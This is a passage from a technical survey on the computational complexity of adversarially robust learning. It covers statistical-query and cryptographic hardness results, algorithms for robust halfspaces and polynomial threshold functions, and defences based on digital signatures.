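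Inputs have n coordinates, and k perpendicular directions are chosen in secret. Along each secret direction, the input follows A if its label is 0 and B if its label is 1. In all other directions it follows a standard Gaussian. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by checking whether at least 90% of its k secret coordinates lie near values of A or near values of B. To fool this classifier, an adversary must move most of the secret coordinates by about 1/√t each, which takes a change of length about √(k/t). If t is a small enough power of n, the proof allows k/t to be any constant, so the classifier can withstand changes of any fixed length, while the inputs have length about √n.

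### Why averages do not reveal the subspace

Let P_U be the density of one class when the secret subspace is U, and G the Gaussian density. Define the correlation of two subspaces U and V as the average, over Gaussian inputs, of the product

(P_U/G − 1)(P_V/G − 1).

The proof shows that one query can detect only a few of the possible subspaces:

1. Different subspaces have a tiny correlation. In the case of a single secret direction, one can expand the correlation of two directions u and v in powers of u·v, and the matching moments cancel all powers up to t. Two random directions have u·v of about 1/√n, so with n = 10,000 and t = 10 the first remaining power is about 10^(−22). Bubeck and colleagues prove a similar bound for k directions.
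2. Suppose that for N subspaces U, the average of a query h under P_U exceeds its Gaussian average by more than τ. Let f be the mean of the N functions P_U/G − 1. The Gaussian average of hf is then more than τ, and since h is at most 1, the Gaussian average of f² is more than τ² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. The Gaussian average of f² is also the mean correlation over all pairs of the N subspaces. This is at most S/N + s, where S bounds the correlation of a subspace with itself and s bounds that of two different ones. Therefore N < S/(τ² − s).

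The same bound applies to averages below the Gaussian one. The number of nearly perpendicular subspaces is exponential in a power of n, and each query rules out only a small fraction of them. For most choices of the secret subspace, an algorithm therefore needs exponentially many queries before any answer has to differ from the answer for pure Gaussian data, and until then it can't distinguish the two classes. This holds even if τ is exponentially small, a precision that would take exponentially many examples to achieve.

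So far, the task is hard even without an adversary. The last step adds one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can separate the classes using that coordinate alone, and standard methods find such a classifier in polynomial time. An adversary who can make changes longer than ρ can overwrite the coordinate, which makes robust learning as hard as the task was without it. Mixing all the coordinates with a Hadamard transform, whose entries are all +1 or −1, gives the same result for the max norm.

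### How few examples contain the answer

The obstacle in this task is not a lack of data. Bubeck and colleagues also proved that if one of N candidate classifiers has robust error at most δ, then about

log N × (δ + δ′)/δ′²

examples are enough to find one with robust error at most δ + δ′. The learner is RERM over the N candidates. The proof needs only a standard bound on how far the observed robust error of one classifier can stray from its true value, applied to all N at once. For the secret subspaces, log N is at most proportional to n, so about n examples are enough for a learner that can try every subspace.

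The theorem extends to infinite families of distributions if a finite list approximates them all. The approximation may move a small part of the probability anywhere, or all of it by a small distance, with a small loss of robustness. Bubeck and colleagues apply this to data that a neural network generates from Gaussian noise. For a network with W weights and L layers, the number of examples needed grows as WL, up to a logarithmic factor.

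They present this as evidence against the view that robust learning of images needs too much data. The bound is polynomial but not small by practical standards. A generator with a million weights and ten layers gives a figure of ten million before the logarithm, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

### Lattice algorithms and noise

Problems that are hard for SQ algorithms are sometimes easy for other algorithms. In 2018, the only problems known to be exponentially hard for SQ algorithms but easy for others involved linear equations over finite fields. Bubeck and colleagues wrote that an efficient algorithm for their real-valued task would be a remarkable breakthrough.

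Three years later, *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) and *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) gave efficient algorithms for close relatives of the task. In these problems, the data are Gaussian except in one secret direction v, where they take only discrete values such as whole numbers. Any n + 1 examples x_i in n dimensions satisfy a linear relation Σ c_i x_i = 0. Taking the inner product with v gives Σ c_i z_i = 0, where the z_i = v·x_i are unknown whole numbers. The LLL algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice, recovers the z_i, and solving the linear equations v·x_i = z_i then gives v. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) confirmed that such problems are hard for SQ algorithms, so the lattice method outperforms every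 SQ algorithm on them.

The lattice method does not solve the 2018 task because of the blurring. LLL finds a shortest vector only up to a factor exponential in n, so Diakonikolas and Kane need noise that is exponentially small in n. The noise in the task of Bubeck and colleagues is 1/t, where t is a small power of n. With n = 10,000 and t = 10, that is 0.1, compared with about 2^(−10,000) for the lattice method. Zadik and colleagues state that their algorithm fails under this kind of noise and leaves the known SQ bounds intact. They add that a noisy version of one problem they solve is provably hard if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, a standard assumption in cryptography. This is some evidence that noise makes these problems hard for all algorithms, though it doesn't cover the 2018 task.

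### Robust classifiers that take too long to run

Under cryptographic assumptions, some tasks are hard to learn robustly for every efficient algorithm, including those that examine individual examples. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function that stretches n/2 random bits into n bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. One class consists of random n-bit strings and the other of the generator's outputs.

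The generator has at most 2^(n/2) outputs, and fewer than 2^(0.97n) strings lie within 0.1n flips of any of them, so almost every random string is farther away. A classifier can therefore withstand an adversary who flips up to 5% of the bits by checking whether any output lies within 0.05n flips of its input. But it would have to search exponentially many outputs, and no efficient classifier can do noticeably better than guessing. Appending the label as an extra bit makes ordinary classification easy but doesn't help an efficient robust classifier.

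Bubeck and colleagues listed four explanations of vulnerability in their first paper. They left out the case where a robust classifier exists, and one can even write it down, but no computer could run it in a reasonable time.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) showed that this can happen even without a cryptographic assumption. Each input consists of the label y, followed by an encoding of a random string x and the bit g(x) + y modulo 2, where g is a fixed function. The encoding uses an error-correcting code that withstands flips in an eighth of its bits. If the adversary overwrites the first part, a classifier can still decode x and g(x) + y, but it needs g(x) to work out y. For most functions g, no efficient algorithm computes g(x) noticeably better than by guessing. However, generating the data also requires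 computing g. A variant avoids this problem by using one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that map the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves.

### Efficient robust classifiers that nobody can find

If a pseudorandom function F_K replaces g, an efficient robust classifier exists, because anyone who has the key K can compute F_K(x) quickly. But a learner sees only examples, and once the adversary has overwritten the first bit, labelling a new input amounts to predicting F_K at a new point. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can do that noticeably better than by guessing. This is in effect Gourdeau and colleagues' reduction with an error-correcting code instead of repeated bits.

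The second paper by Bubeck and colleagues tried to reach the same conclusion using a generator whose outputs anyone who knows two secret primes can easily recognise. They stated that the resulting efficient classifier withstands the largest possible changes. Degwekar and colleagues found that the known procedure for recognising outputs handles only a constant number of flipped bits, because it works only on the exact output and so must try every possible set of flips. For a string of 10,000 bits and three flips, there are about 1.7 × 10^11 candidates. Whether the primes help against more flips is an open question in computational number theory, but adding an error-correcting code repairs the construction.

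In all these tasks, the fragile bit is an obvious addition, and without it the data would be hard to classify even with no adversary. Degwekar and colleagues also give a task without such a bit. Its inputs are strings of 8n bits. Strings in class 0 satisfy 2n parity checks, each requiring an even number of 1s in certain positions, and strings in class 1 are class 0 strings with every bit flipped. With enough examples, a learner can find all the checks by Gaussian elimination, then classify perfectly and generate new examples.

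A typical check involves about half of the positions, so a modest number of random flips makes its result useless. But the designer has hidden n sparse checks among the combinations of the 2n checks. Each sparse check involves an odd number of positions, about √n/3, and each position occurs in at most about √n/3 sparse checks. An adversary who flips √n bits can therefore change the results of at most n/3 sparse checks. In class 1, every bit is flipped, so all the sparse checks fail, and the adversary can make at most n/3 of them pass. Counting the failures therefore gives an efficient robust classifier. With n = 10,000, it withstands 100 flips in a string of 80,000 bits.

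Finding the sparse checks is infeasible under the learning parity with noise assumption, the assumption that no efficient algorithm can distinguish slightly corrupted codewords of a random linear code from random strings. In a similar task with a smaller code, a slow classifier withstands flips in a tenth of the bits. Under a stronger assumption, no efficient classifier can do so, even with unlimited time to study the code in advance.

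| Task | Robust classifier | Who cannot learn one | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret subspace | Efficient | SQ algorithms | None |
| Outputs of a pseudorandom generator | Too slow to run | Any efficient learner | One-way functions exist |
| Encoded values of a hard function g | Too slow to run | Any efficient learner | None |
| Encoded values of F_K | Efficient | Any efficient learner | One-way functions exist |
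| Strings with hidden sparse checks | Efficient | Any efficient learner | Learning parity with noise is hard |

### From a hard task to cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, which they call a win-win result: either robust learning is feasible, or its hardness yields useful cryptography. Suppose that an efficient process generates the data and that two conditions hold. First, some classifier R is right with probability at least 90% on each class, whatever the adversary does. Second, a single efficient attack P works against all efficient learners, in the sense that any classifier they produce labels the altered input P(x) correctly with probability at most 60%. Then one-way functions exist. The proof has four steps:

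1. Apply P to random inputs from each class. This gives two new distributions, X_0 and X_1.
2. These distributions are very different. R outputs 1 with probability at least 0.9 on X_1 and at most 0.1 on X_0, so some event has probabilities that differ by at least 0.8.
3. No efficient algorithm can distinguish them well. An algorithm that did so after seeing training data would be a learned classifier that is right on P(x) more than 60% of the time.
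4. Two efficiently generated distributions that are far apart but hard to distinguish give a one-way function, by a standard theorem.

The last step is easiest to see if X_0 and X_1 hardly overlap. One function takes a bit b and random bits r, and outputs the sample from X_b that r produces. Anyone who could invert this function would recover b from the sample, and so would distinguish X_0 from X_1. The general theorem also covers distributions with some overlap, such as those in step 2.

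Some tasks come close to giving public-key encryption. The sender encrypts a bit b by generating a new input from class b and applying P. The receiver decrypts it with the robust classifier, which serves as the secret key. This works only if the public can generate new examples of both classes, as in the task with the sparse checks, and someone can create the task together with its robust classifier. The second condition may fail for naturally occurring tasks.

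Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if public-key encryption, or even one-way functions, arose from classifying images. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that natural tasks with a robust classifier probably also have an efficient learner that researchers haven't found yet. This is the fourth explanation on Bubeck and colleagues' list.

The theorem supports this reading only in part, because it requires one attack that works against every efficiently learned classifier. Real attackers usually adapt the alteration to the classifier they are attacking, for example by following its gradient. Nobody knows whether one-way functions must exist if an efficient attack can find adversarial examples for every learned classifier but has to query the classifier to do so. For every time limit T, Degwekar and colleagues can construct one attack that defeats all classifiers running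 within T, but the attack itself takes longer than T, so step 3 fails. Image recognition could therefore be intractable to learn robustly without producing any cryptography.

Cryptography is linked to ordinary learning as well as robust learning. Gourdeau and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Blum and others showing how to build cryptographic primitives from ordinary learning problems that are hard on average.

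### Whether natural tasks are hard in this way

All of these tasks can be criticized as artificial, since their designers planted a secret in the data. Bubeck and colleagues accept this criticism and call hardness for natural distributions the most important question for their thesis. They add that the question is hard even to state, because researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images looks like. Degwekar and colleagues consider their task with parity checks more natural than the others, since coding theorists had studied noisy codewords long before adversarial examples, but it is still far from the tasks that image classifiers are given in practice.

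Tasks whose classes are far apart can still be hard to learn robustly, so distance alone does not guarantee that natural tasks are easier. In the first paper, the robust classifier withstands changes of length at most about √log n, and Bubeck and colleagues asked how large this margin must be before efficient learning becomes possible. Within months, the cryptographic tasks showed that learning can remain hard even when the tolerable change is a constant fraction of the bits. An argument that images are easy to learn robustly must therefore use some property of images other than the distance between classes.

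People recognise objects quickly and robustly, which is evidence against the case in which every robust classifier is too slow to run. It is weaker evidence that robust classifiers can be learned efficiently. A person who can read the hidden features of an image may be like someone who has the key K, and an efficient algorithm may not be able to recover that key from labelled photographs. But evolution and childhood experience produced human vision, so some feasible process can find a robust classifier, at least with much richer data than labelled photographs.

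Experiments can't easily distinguish a computational obstacle from a lack of data. The wide gap between training and test accuracy under attack that Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 may reflect a shortage of examples, but a large network trained on the secret-subspace task could show the same gap with enough data to identify the subspace, by memorising its sample instead of finding the subspace. For classes of small VC and dual VC dimension, the bagging results of 2026 reduce robust learning to a moderate number of RERM calls, so any computational hardness must lie in RERM itself.

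As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved this kind of hardness for image recognition or any other natural task. Blanc and colleagues proved a tradeoff in 2025 that weakens the assumptions behind hard learning problems, but the labels in their class also hide the solution to a logical formula.

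## Efficient robust learning of halfspaces and polynomial threshold functions

For simple classes of classifiers and ordinary perturbation sets, robust learning can be done in polynomial time if robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) can. For halfspaces, RERM is efficient as long as some halfspace fits the data robustly.

### Halfspaces without label noise

A halfspace outputs the sign of w·x + b. Suppose the adversary may add any η whose norm is at most ρ. The dual norm of w, written |w|*, is the largest value of w·η over all η of norm at most 1. The adversary can therefore shift the score by up to ρ|w|* in either direction, and the halfspace labels every alteration of (x, y) correctly exactly when

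y(w·x + b) > ρ|w|*.

The L_p norm of η is the p-th root of the sum of the |η_i|^p, and its dual is the L_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is its own dual. The dual of the max norm (p = ∞) is the sum of the |w_i|.

RERM has to find w and b that satisfy this condition for every training example. The solutions form a convex set. If two pairs (w, b) satisfy the condition, so does their average, because the left side is linear and the dual norm of an average is at most the average of the dual norms. For the max norm, the problem is a linear program with extra variables s_i ≥ |w_i| and the constraint y(w·x + b) ≥ ρ Σ s_i + 1 for each example. Adding the 1 doesn't rule out any classifier, since multiplying w and b by a positive number doesn't change the classifier.

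Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) determined which other perturbation sets allow this in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*. RERM needs an efficient separation oracle, a procedure that either confirms that a point lies in the convex hull of U(x) or returns a hyperplane separating the point from U(x). U(x) itself need not be convex, because a halfspace that labels all points of U(x) correctly also labels every average of them correctly.

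The algorithm uses the ellipsoid method, which keeps an ellipsoid containing the solutions and repeatedly tests its centre, a candidate w. The oracle helps find an altered example z, with label y, that w mislabels, if there is one. Every solution w′ satisfies y(w′·z) > 0 (with the constant b absorbed into w′) but w does not, so the algorithm uses this inequality to rule out w and shrink the ellipsoid. The number of candidates tested is polynomial in the number of coordinates n and the number of digits in the data.

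Montasser and colleagues also proved that an approximate separation oracle is necessary even to compute the robust error of one halfspace on one example. Graph cuts give a perturbation set without such an oracle. Each input has a coordinate for each pair of nodes in a graph, and the adversary divides the nodes into two groups and adds 1 to the coordinate of every separated pair. If a halfspace has weight 1 on the pairs joined by an edge and 0 elsewhere, finding the best attack means finding the division that cuts the most edges, which is NP-hard.

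### From RERM to an efficient learner

If U(x) is x plus a fixed convex symmetric set, such as a ball, a single RERM call is enough to learn halfspaces robustly. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal showed in 2018 that the robust errors of halfspaces then have VC dimension at most n + 1, so uniform convergence holds.

For other perturbation maps, a learner may have to combine several RERMs. With 10,000 examples and 100 coordinates, the 2019 boosting learner would call RERM about 10^404 times. For halfspaces, the bagging learners of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri need only polynomially many calls. Halfspaces are therefore efficiently learnable without label noise for every perturbation map that has an efficient separation oracle.

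The same holds for any class with an efficient RERM and a polynomial d*. In the agnostic setting, the learner must also be able to compute robust errors efficiently, and RERM must work on data that no classifier in the class fits. Halfspaces fail the last requirement. Ben-David and Simon proved in 2000 that agnostic proper learning of halfspaces in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/ρ is NP-hard.

### Random label noise

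Efficient robust learning is still possible when label errors are random. Suppose some halfspace labels all inputs robustly, and each label then flips independently with probability β < 1/2. Minimising the hinge loss is a standard approach, but examples with flipped labels can pull w away from the right answer. The loss is 0 for examples that w classifies correctly by at least ρ and otherwise grows linearly with the shortfall, so an example with a flipped label has a larger loss the farther it lies on the correct side.

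Montasser and colleagues tilt the hinge. With |w|* at most 1 and s = y(w·x), their loss falls at rate (1 − λ)/ρ as s rises to ρ, and keeps falling at the lower rate λ/ρ beyond that, where λ is slightly larger than β. Now take an input that lies more than ρ on its correct side and move it farther out. With probability β its label is flipped and the loss rises at rate (1 − λ)/ρ. Otherwise the loss falls at rate λ/ρ. The average rate is

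[β(1 − λ) − (1 − β)λ]/ρ = (β − λ)/ρ,

which is close to zero, so distant examples hardly pull w at all. With 20% noise, for instance, a fifth of the labels push with strength 0.8 and the rest push back with strength 0.2.

The tilted loss is convex, and a form of stochastic gradient descent minimises it in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/ρ and 1/(1 − 2β), for every L_p norm. The resulting halfspace has robust error at most β + ε on the noisy labels, and no classifier can do better than β. This guarantee holds at a slightly smaller radius, (1 − c)ρ instead of ρ, for any constant c > 0.

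### Arbitrary label noise

There is strong evidence that learning halfspaces is intractable for arbitrary input distributions when the labels can be wrong in any pattern, even without an adversary. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, therefore relaxed the goal. They assumed inputs of Euclidean length at most 1 and compared the learner with OPT, the lowest robust error of any halfspace at radius ρ. Their proper learner achieves robust error at most 1.01 OPT + ε at the slightly smaller radius 0.99ρ. It needs about 1/(ε²ρ²) examples, whatever the number of coordinates n, and runs in time polynomial in n/ε times 2^(1/ρ²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Improper learners can reduce that exponent to about 1/ρ, but the number of examples they need is exponential in 1/ρ, and they guarantee only low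 ordinary error.

A year later, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, gave a simpler algorithm that works for every L_p norm with p ≥ 2. It uses an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates w after each mistake. If some halfspace fits all of these examples with margin ρ, the online learner makes at most M mistakes. To get within a factor of 1.1 of OPT, the algorithm works as follows:

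1. Find the training examples that the current w gets wrong at the slightly smaller radius. Pick one at random and feed it to the online learner.
2. If w makes more than 1.1 times as many errors as the best halfspace, that halfspace is right on at least 1/11 of the examples that w gets wrong. The random pick is then one of these with probability at least 1/11.
3. Before each pick, stop with probability 1/2 and output w, since the algorithm doesn't know OPT and can't tell when w is good enough.
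4. If every pick is an example that the best halfspace gets right, there can be at most M of them before w is good enough. The algorithm therefore succeeds with probability at least 40^(−(M+1)). Repeat it about 40^(M+1) times and keep the best result.

For a fixed finite p, known online learners have M of order 1/ρ², so the running time is 2^(O(1/ρ²)) times a polynomial in n/ε. For the max norm, M is of order (log n)/ρ², so the running time is n^(O(1/ρ²)) times a polynomial in 1/ε. If we ignore the constants in the exponents, ρ = 0.1 and n = 1,000 make the exponential factor about 10^30 for finite p and 10^300 for the max norm. For photographs with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a change of 8 brightness levels corresponds to a ρ of about 0.063, so 1/ρ² is about 254.

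### Whether the max norm is harder

Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave a lower bound for the max norm. For any function f, no proper learner that comes within a factor of 1.5 of OPT, at a radius slightly below ρ, runs in time f(1/ρ) × n^(o(1/ρ²)) × poly(1/ε). Their algorithm for finite p is faster than this bound allows for the max norm, so the max norm would be strictly harder.

The proof starts from Label Cover, the problem of choosing a label for each of k nodes so that neighbouring choices agree. Trying all combinations takes about n^k steps. The intended halfspace has weight 1/k on the coordinate for each node's chosen label, so the |w_i| sum to 1. Each training input assigns random signs to the coordinates, but gives the same sign to labels that agree. If the choices agree in groups of Δ, the score is a sum of k/Δ terms of size Δ/k with random signs, and its typical size is √(Δ/k).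 If no choices agree, the score has k terms of size 1/k, and its typical size is 1/√k. A good labelling therefore has a margin √Δ times as large. Since ρ is of order 1/√k, the n^k steps of exhaustive search correspond to n^(1/ρ²), up to a constant in the exponent.

This bound assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that exponential time is necessary even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates some constant fraction of the clauses. The 2019 paper used the randomised form of the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that its Euclidean algorithm is nearly optimal among proper learners. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refute both assumptions, because an algorithm that decides satisfiability also distinguishes the two cases of the gap version. Both lower bounds and the proof that the max norm is harder therefore rest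 on false assumptions.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove two hardness results for the Euclidean norm that do not depend on these hypotheses. If NP ≠ RP (efficient randomised algorithms with one-sided error cannot solve every problem in NP), no proper learner runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/ρ, even if its error may exceed OPT by any constant factor. If FPT ≠ W[1], no proper learner that matches OPT up to ε runs in time f(1/ρ) times a polynomial in n and 1/ε. Allowing their algorithm an extra 1% of OPT therefore affects the running time it can achieve.

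### Polynomial threshold functions

A polynomial threshold function (PTF) of degree k outputs the sign of a polynomial p(x) of degree at most k. Halfspaces are the PTFs of degree 1. Any PTF of degree k is a halfspace in a larger space that has a coordinate for every product of at most k input coordinates. Without an adversary or label noise, one can therefore learn PTFs of fixed degree by linear programming. With an adversary, the ellipsoid method must also find altered inputs that the current PTF mislabels, which means maximising a polynomial over the allowed inputs.

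*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies this problem for the max norm. At degree 1, the signs of the weights give the exact maximum over a box. At degree 2, finding the maximum is NP-hard, so the paper gives an approximate attack that either finds an adversarial example within distance cρ or proves that there is none within ρ, where c is of order √(log n).

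Their attack replaces each change z_i with a vector u_i of length at most ρ, so a product z_i z_j becomes the inner product u_i·u_j, and a linear term z_i becomes u_i·u_0 for a fixed unit vector u_0. A semidefinite program finds the vectors that maximise the resulting score in polynomial time. The program's maximum is at least the true maximum over changes z, because setting u_i = z_i u_0 gives the same score as z. If the program's maximum is negative, x has no adversarial example within ρ.

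If it is positive, the attack draws a random Gaussian vector ζ perpendicular to u_0 and changes coordinate i by u_i·u_0 + u_i·ζ. The average product of two such changes is u_i·u_j, so the average score equals the maximum of the program, and a constant fraction of draws reach at least this average. Each change is Gaussian, with mean and standard deviation at most ρ in size. The largest of the n changes rarely exceeds a constant times ρ√(log n), which gives the factor c.

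For example, take the score

p(x) = −(x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3) − t

with t > 0, and attack the point x = 0, where the score is −t and the label is −1. Let ρ = 1. The score is linear in each coordinate separately, so its maximum is at a corner of the box. At a corner with mixed signs, two of the products are −1 and one is +1, so the maximum is 1 − t. The semidefinite program can do better by using three unit vectors at angles of 120 degrees to each other. Each inner product is then −1/2, and the maximum is 3/2 − t.

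| Value of t | Adversarial example within 1 | Result of the semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Yes, such as (1, −1, 0) | Positive, so the attack finds one, possibly farther away |
| 1.2 | No | Positive, so the attack finds one outside the box |
| 1.6 | No | Negative, which proves that there is none |

For t = 1.2, the rounding step might return (1.3, −0.2, −1.1). This point has a score of 1.47 − 1.2 = 0.27, so it is an adversarial example, but at distance 1.3.

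Using this attack inside the ellipsoid method gives a learner. If some degree-2 PTF has no robust errors at radius ρ, the learner finds one with robust error at most ε at radius ρ/c. Awasthi and colleagues showed that the achievable c is limited by the hardness of a well-studied problem, maximising Σ a_ij x_i x_j over x_i = ±1. If approximating this maximum within a factor h is NP-hard and NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time learner that outputs degree-2 PTFs can achieve a c much smaller than √h. The best known approximation factor is about log n, and their c matches its square root. Arora and colleagues showed in 2005 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum within some fixed power of log n unless NP has quasi-polynomial algorithms. If the learner must keep the full radius (c = 1), even guaranteeing a robust error below 1/4 is intractable if NP ≠ RP.

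The proof uses about n² labelled points, chosen so that any degree-2 PTF that labels them all correctly has nearly the intended coefficients. Without this constraint, a learner could output a different PTF that is easier to check, so the hardness of attacking one given PTF would not be enough to prove the result. Learners that output something other than a PTF might still succeed. Bagging doesn't provide such a learner, since it would have to solve the same hard RERM problem many times.

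### The semidefinite attack on neural networks

Awasthi and colleagues adapted the attack to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The adaptation uses the identity ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2 and the fact that |t| is the maximum of st over s between −1 and 1. Units that help the attacker contribute products of s and the changes z_i, which the program treats like the terms of a degree-2 polynomial. The attack has no proven approximation factor for networks, but a negative maximum of the program still certifies the input.

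They compared it with projected gradient descent, the standard attack at the time, which repeatedly takes a gradient step and then moves back into the allowed box. The network had 1,024 hidden units and had been adversarially trained on handwritten digits.

| Largest change per pixel (brightness from 0 to 1) | Images tested | Semidefinite attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 where the gradient attack succeeded | 297 |
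| 0.3 | 800 where it failed | 244 |
| 0.01 | 138 where it succeeded | 138 |
| 0.01 | 100 where it failed, with the smallest gap between the top two scores | 45 |

The network had been trained against projected gradient descent, so it may have become better at resisting this attack than other attacks. Either way, the failure of one gradient attack was weak evidence that an image was safe. The semidefinite program took about 200 seconds per image on a desktop computer, even though it targeted only the second most likely label, so it was far too slow to use in training.

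### Gaussian inputs

The hardness results above allow any input distribution. If the coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, every halfspace is robust on most inputs, because the probability of lying within ρ of a given hyperplane is at most about 0.8ρ. The robust error of a proper agnostic learner is therefore at most its ordinary error plus 0.8ρ. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives such a learner for halfspaces with running time n^(O(1/ε²)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε^2.5)). It also gives the first efficient proper learner for classifiers that combine a fixed number of halfspaces, for which only exhaustive search was available before.

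The older method, polynomial regression, is improper because it outputs a PTF rather than a halfspace. It fits a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² to the labels, and the resulting PTF can be accurate but fragile. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, give the example of the sign of the product x1x2⋯xk with k = 1/ε², which flips whenever one coordinate crosses zero. For ε = 0.1, a change of length 0.01 is enough to flip the sign for about 55% of inputs.

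They repaired the method by limiting how often small random changes may flip the label, then correcting the remaining isolated points, whose random neighbours mostly have the other label. The running time is still n^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Correcting isolated points works for halfspaces, but would erase a narrow band between two parallel hyperplanes, because every point in the band looks isolated.

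*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) extended robust learning to all classifiers with a small boundary. A classifier has boundary profile K if, for every ρ, a random input lies within ρ of the decision boundary with probability at most Kρ. K is constant for halfspaces and balls, of order √(log k) for intersections of k halfspaces, and of order n^(1/4) for convex sets.

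A direct approach would look for a polynomial that fits the labels and whose values vary little, on average, within distance ρ of an input. But computing how much a polynomial varies within a ball is NP-hard. The new algorithm avoids this with an extra coordinate a, an idea that came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It searches for a polynomial Q(x, a) that rises at least as fast in a as it can change in x:

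|∇_x Q| ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

For any input y within ρ of x, moving in a straight line from (x, ρ) to (y, 0) cannot increase Q, because the change in the first argument can raise Q by no more than the decrease in the second argument lowers it. So Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, ρ), and similarly Q(y, 0) ≥ Q(x, −ρ). The difference Q(x, ρ) − Q(x, −ρ) therefore bounds how much Q(·, 0) varies within the ball of radius ρ around x, and its average is easy to estimate and linear in the coefficients of Q. All the constraints are convex. The actual algorithm allows tiny violations of the constraints and smooths Q to limit their effect. It then turns the polynomial into a classifier by applying a few randomly chosen thresholds, each in its own part of the input space.

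The learned classifier's ordinary error is within ε of that of the best classifier with profile K, and a random input lies within ρ of the learned classifier's boundary with probability O(Kρ). If Kρ is at most of order ε, the running time is n^(K²/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches the lower bound for statistical query algorithms that learn the same class without a robustness requirement, so under Gaussian inputs robustness adds little to the running time. The running time is still prohibitive, since the expression equals 10^200 for n = 100, K = 1 and ε = 0.1.

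Lange and colleagues also show that this class is too rich to learn without an assumption on the inputs. The data could consist of exponentially many points that are far apart, such as the codewords of an error-correcting code. Any labelling of these points is robust, so a learner would have to see a constant fraction of them.

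## Defences that rely on the attacker's limited computation

A robust classifier, as defined so far, has few adversarial examples. For security, it would be enough if attackers could not find them. Cryptography already relies on attackers' limited computation. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation could break any method that encrypts a long message with a short key, but real eavesdroppers don't have it. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether classifiers can be protected in the same way.

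The NP-hardness of attacking ReLU networks isn't enough for a defence that relies on the attacker's limited computation, because an attack can be hard on networks built from logical formulas and easy on trained ones. When the coordinates of the input are independent, a polynomial-time attack needs only a few more changes than an attack with unlimited computation. Garg and colleagues therefore designed a task whose inputs have strongly dependent parts.

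### Signed inputs

In their model, an attacker receives a random example (x, y), can query the classifier h, and can draw further examples. The attacker wins by flipping at most b bits of x so that h outputs a wrong label. The classifier may also reject an altered input, and then the attacker loses. The computational robust error of h is the highest probability, up to a negligible amount, that any polynomial-size attacker wins.

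The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature σ for a message x, and anyone can check it with the matching verification key. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

Let h be any classifier that has ordinary error α but is vulnerable to b flips, and attach a signature σ to every input x. A new classifier rejects x if its signature is invalid and otherwise outputs h(x). An attacker who alters x must forge a signature for the altered version. An attacker with unlimited computation could do this by trying every possible signature.

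The new classifier needs the verification key, which a learner might not be able to work out from examples. Garg and colleagues therefore draw a new pair of keys for each input and include the verification key in the input. The attacker could substitute a different verification key and sign the altered x with the matching secret key. To prevent this, they encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, so that a limited number of flips cannot turn it into another key.

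For example, suppose the encoded key has 20,000 bits and withstands 2,000 flips, and a signature has 500 bits. An efficient attacker who may flip 2,000 bits wins with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited computation can do at least as well with b + 500 flips as with b flips against h.

Some systems, such as a car reading traffic signs, must act on an input even if it looks suspicious. For these, Garg and colleagues give a second task, in which the classifier always outputs a label. Each input contains n copies of one string, which is a valid signature if the label is 1 and an invalid one if the label is 0. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which takes more flips than it is allowed, and can turn a 0 into a 1 only by forging a signature. An attacker with unlimited computation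 can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it over one copy, so it succeeds on every input with label 0, which is half of them.

The first construction can also be added to a task that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly. In the combined task, attackers with unlimited computation can fool every classifier that an efficient learner can find, but some classifier withstands all efficient attackers.

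### Why natural inputs carry no signature

Only the holder of a secret key can compute a signature, and the signature depends on every bit of the message. The pixels of a photograph come from light, sensor noise and compression, none of which uses a secret key. A camera could sign its files, but the classifier would then reject resized photographs. An attacker could also put a sticker on a traffic sign and let the camera sign a picture of the result.

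Anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign any x, so the signatures in the construction do not show where an input came from. They help only because the attacker must stay close to a given input, which makes that input's encoded key too hard to replace.

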